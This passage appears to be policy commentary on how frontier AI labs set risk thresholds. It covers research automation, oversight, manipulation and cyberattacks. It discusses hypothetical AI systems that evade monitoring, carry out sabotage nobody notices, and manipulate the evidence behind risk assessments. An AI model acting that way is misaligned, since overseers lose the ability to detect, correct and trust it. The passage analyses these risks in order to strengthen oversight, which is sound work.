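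Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much of the labs' research AI performs. These figures would help compare AI with a human workforce, but companies also need to record how long the work takes with less AI assistance. Otherwise the comparison will become guesswork as people forget how they used to work.

#### Oversight

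The frameworks fit the proposed rule least well here. OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control describes a model that is better than the most expert humans at most complex projects and that monitoring can't reliably catch. If a model has to meet both conditions, one that evades monitoring but is only average at research doesn't qualify, even though overseers have lost track of it too. The ability to evade monitoring should count separately, however the model compares with experts, although a more capable model could do more harm with it.

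Anthropic's threshold for sabotage applies when AI systems have enough access and ability that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. It doesn't compare the AI with an expert. As part of its evidence for safety, a developer might show that its models can't carry out irreversible sabotage, which Anthropic says would generally mean sabotage that nobody notices. Whether anyone notices depends on who is looking, so the developer would have to describe its overseers as well as its models. The *Measurements* page proposes publishing figures on how well Anthropic can oversee and intervene in its agents' actions, and these could become the evidence for a threshold.

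Companies also need to consider oversight and automation together, because researchers do much of the overseeing. As AI takes over their work, fewer people may understand the work well enough to judge the next model. Anthropic warns that by the time AI reaches the company's automation threshold, AI systems might be producing much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. Companies should therefore set an oversight threshold that AI will reach before the automation threshold, while they still have staff who can do the work themselves and check whether monitoring is missing anything.

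#### Harms that depend on the target

Manipulation doesn't fit any of these categories well. If an AI can change people's political beliefs, it may matter little whether its user is a novice or an expert. The relevant human is the person it tries to persuade, and that person's resistance depends on whether they are alone with a chatbot or can talk to friends and read a newspaper. OpenAI has no settled tiers for this risk and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

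Cyberattacks are partly similar because their danger depends on how quickly defenders can repair their systems. A model that finds a flaw in an hour is less dangerous to a company that can fix it the same day than to a hospital that needs six months. Thresholds for such harms should specify the target's staff, tools and time as carefully as the attacker's.
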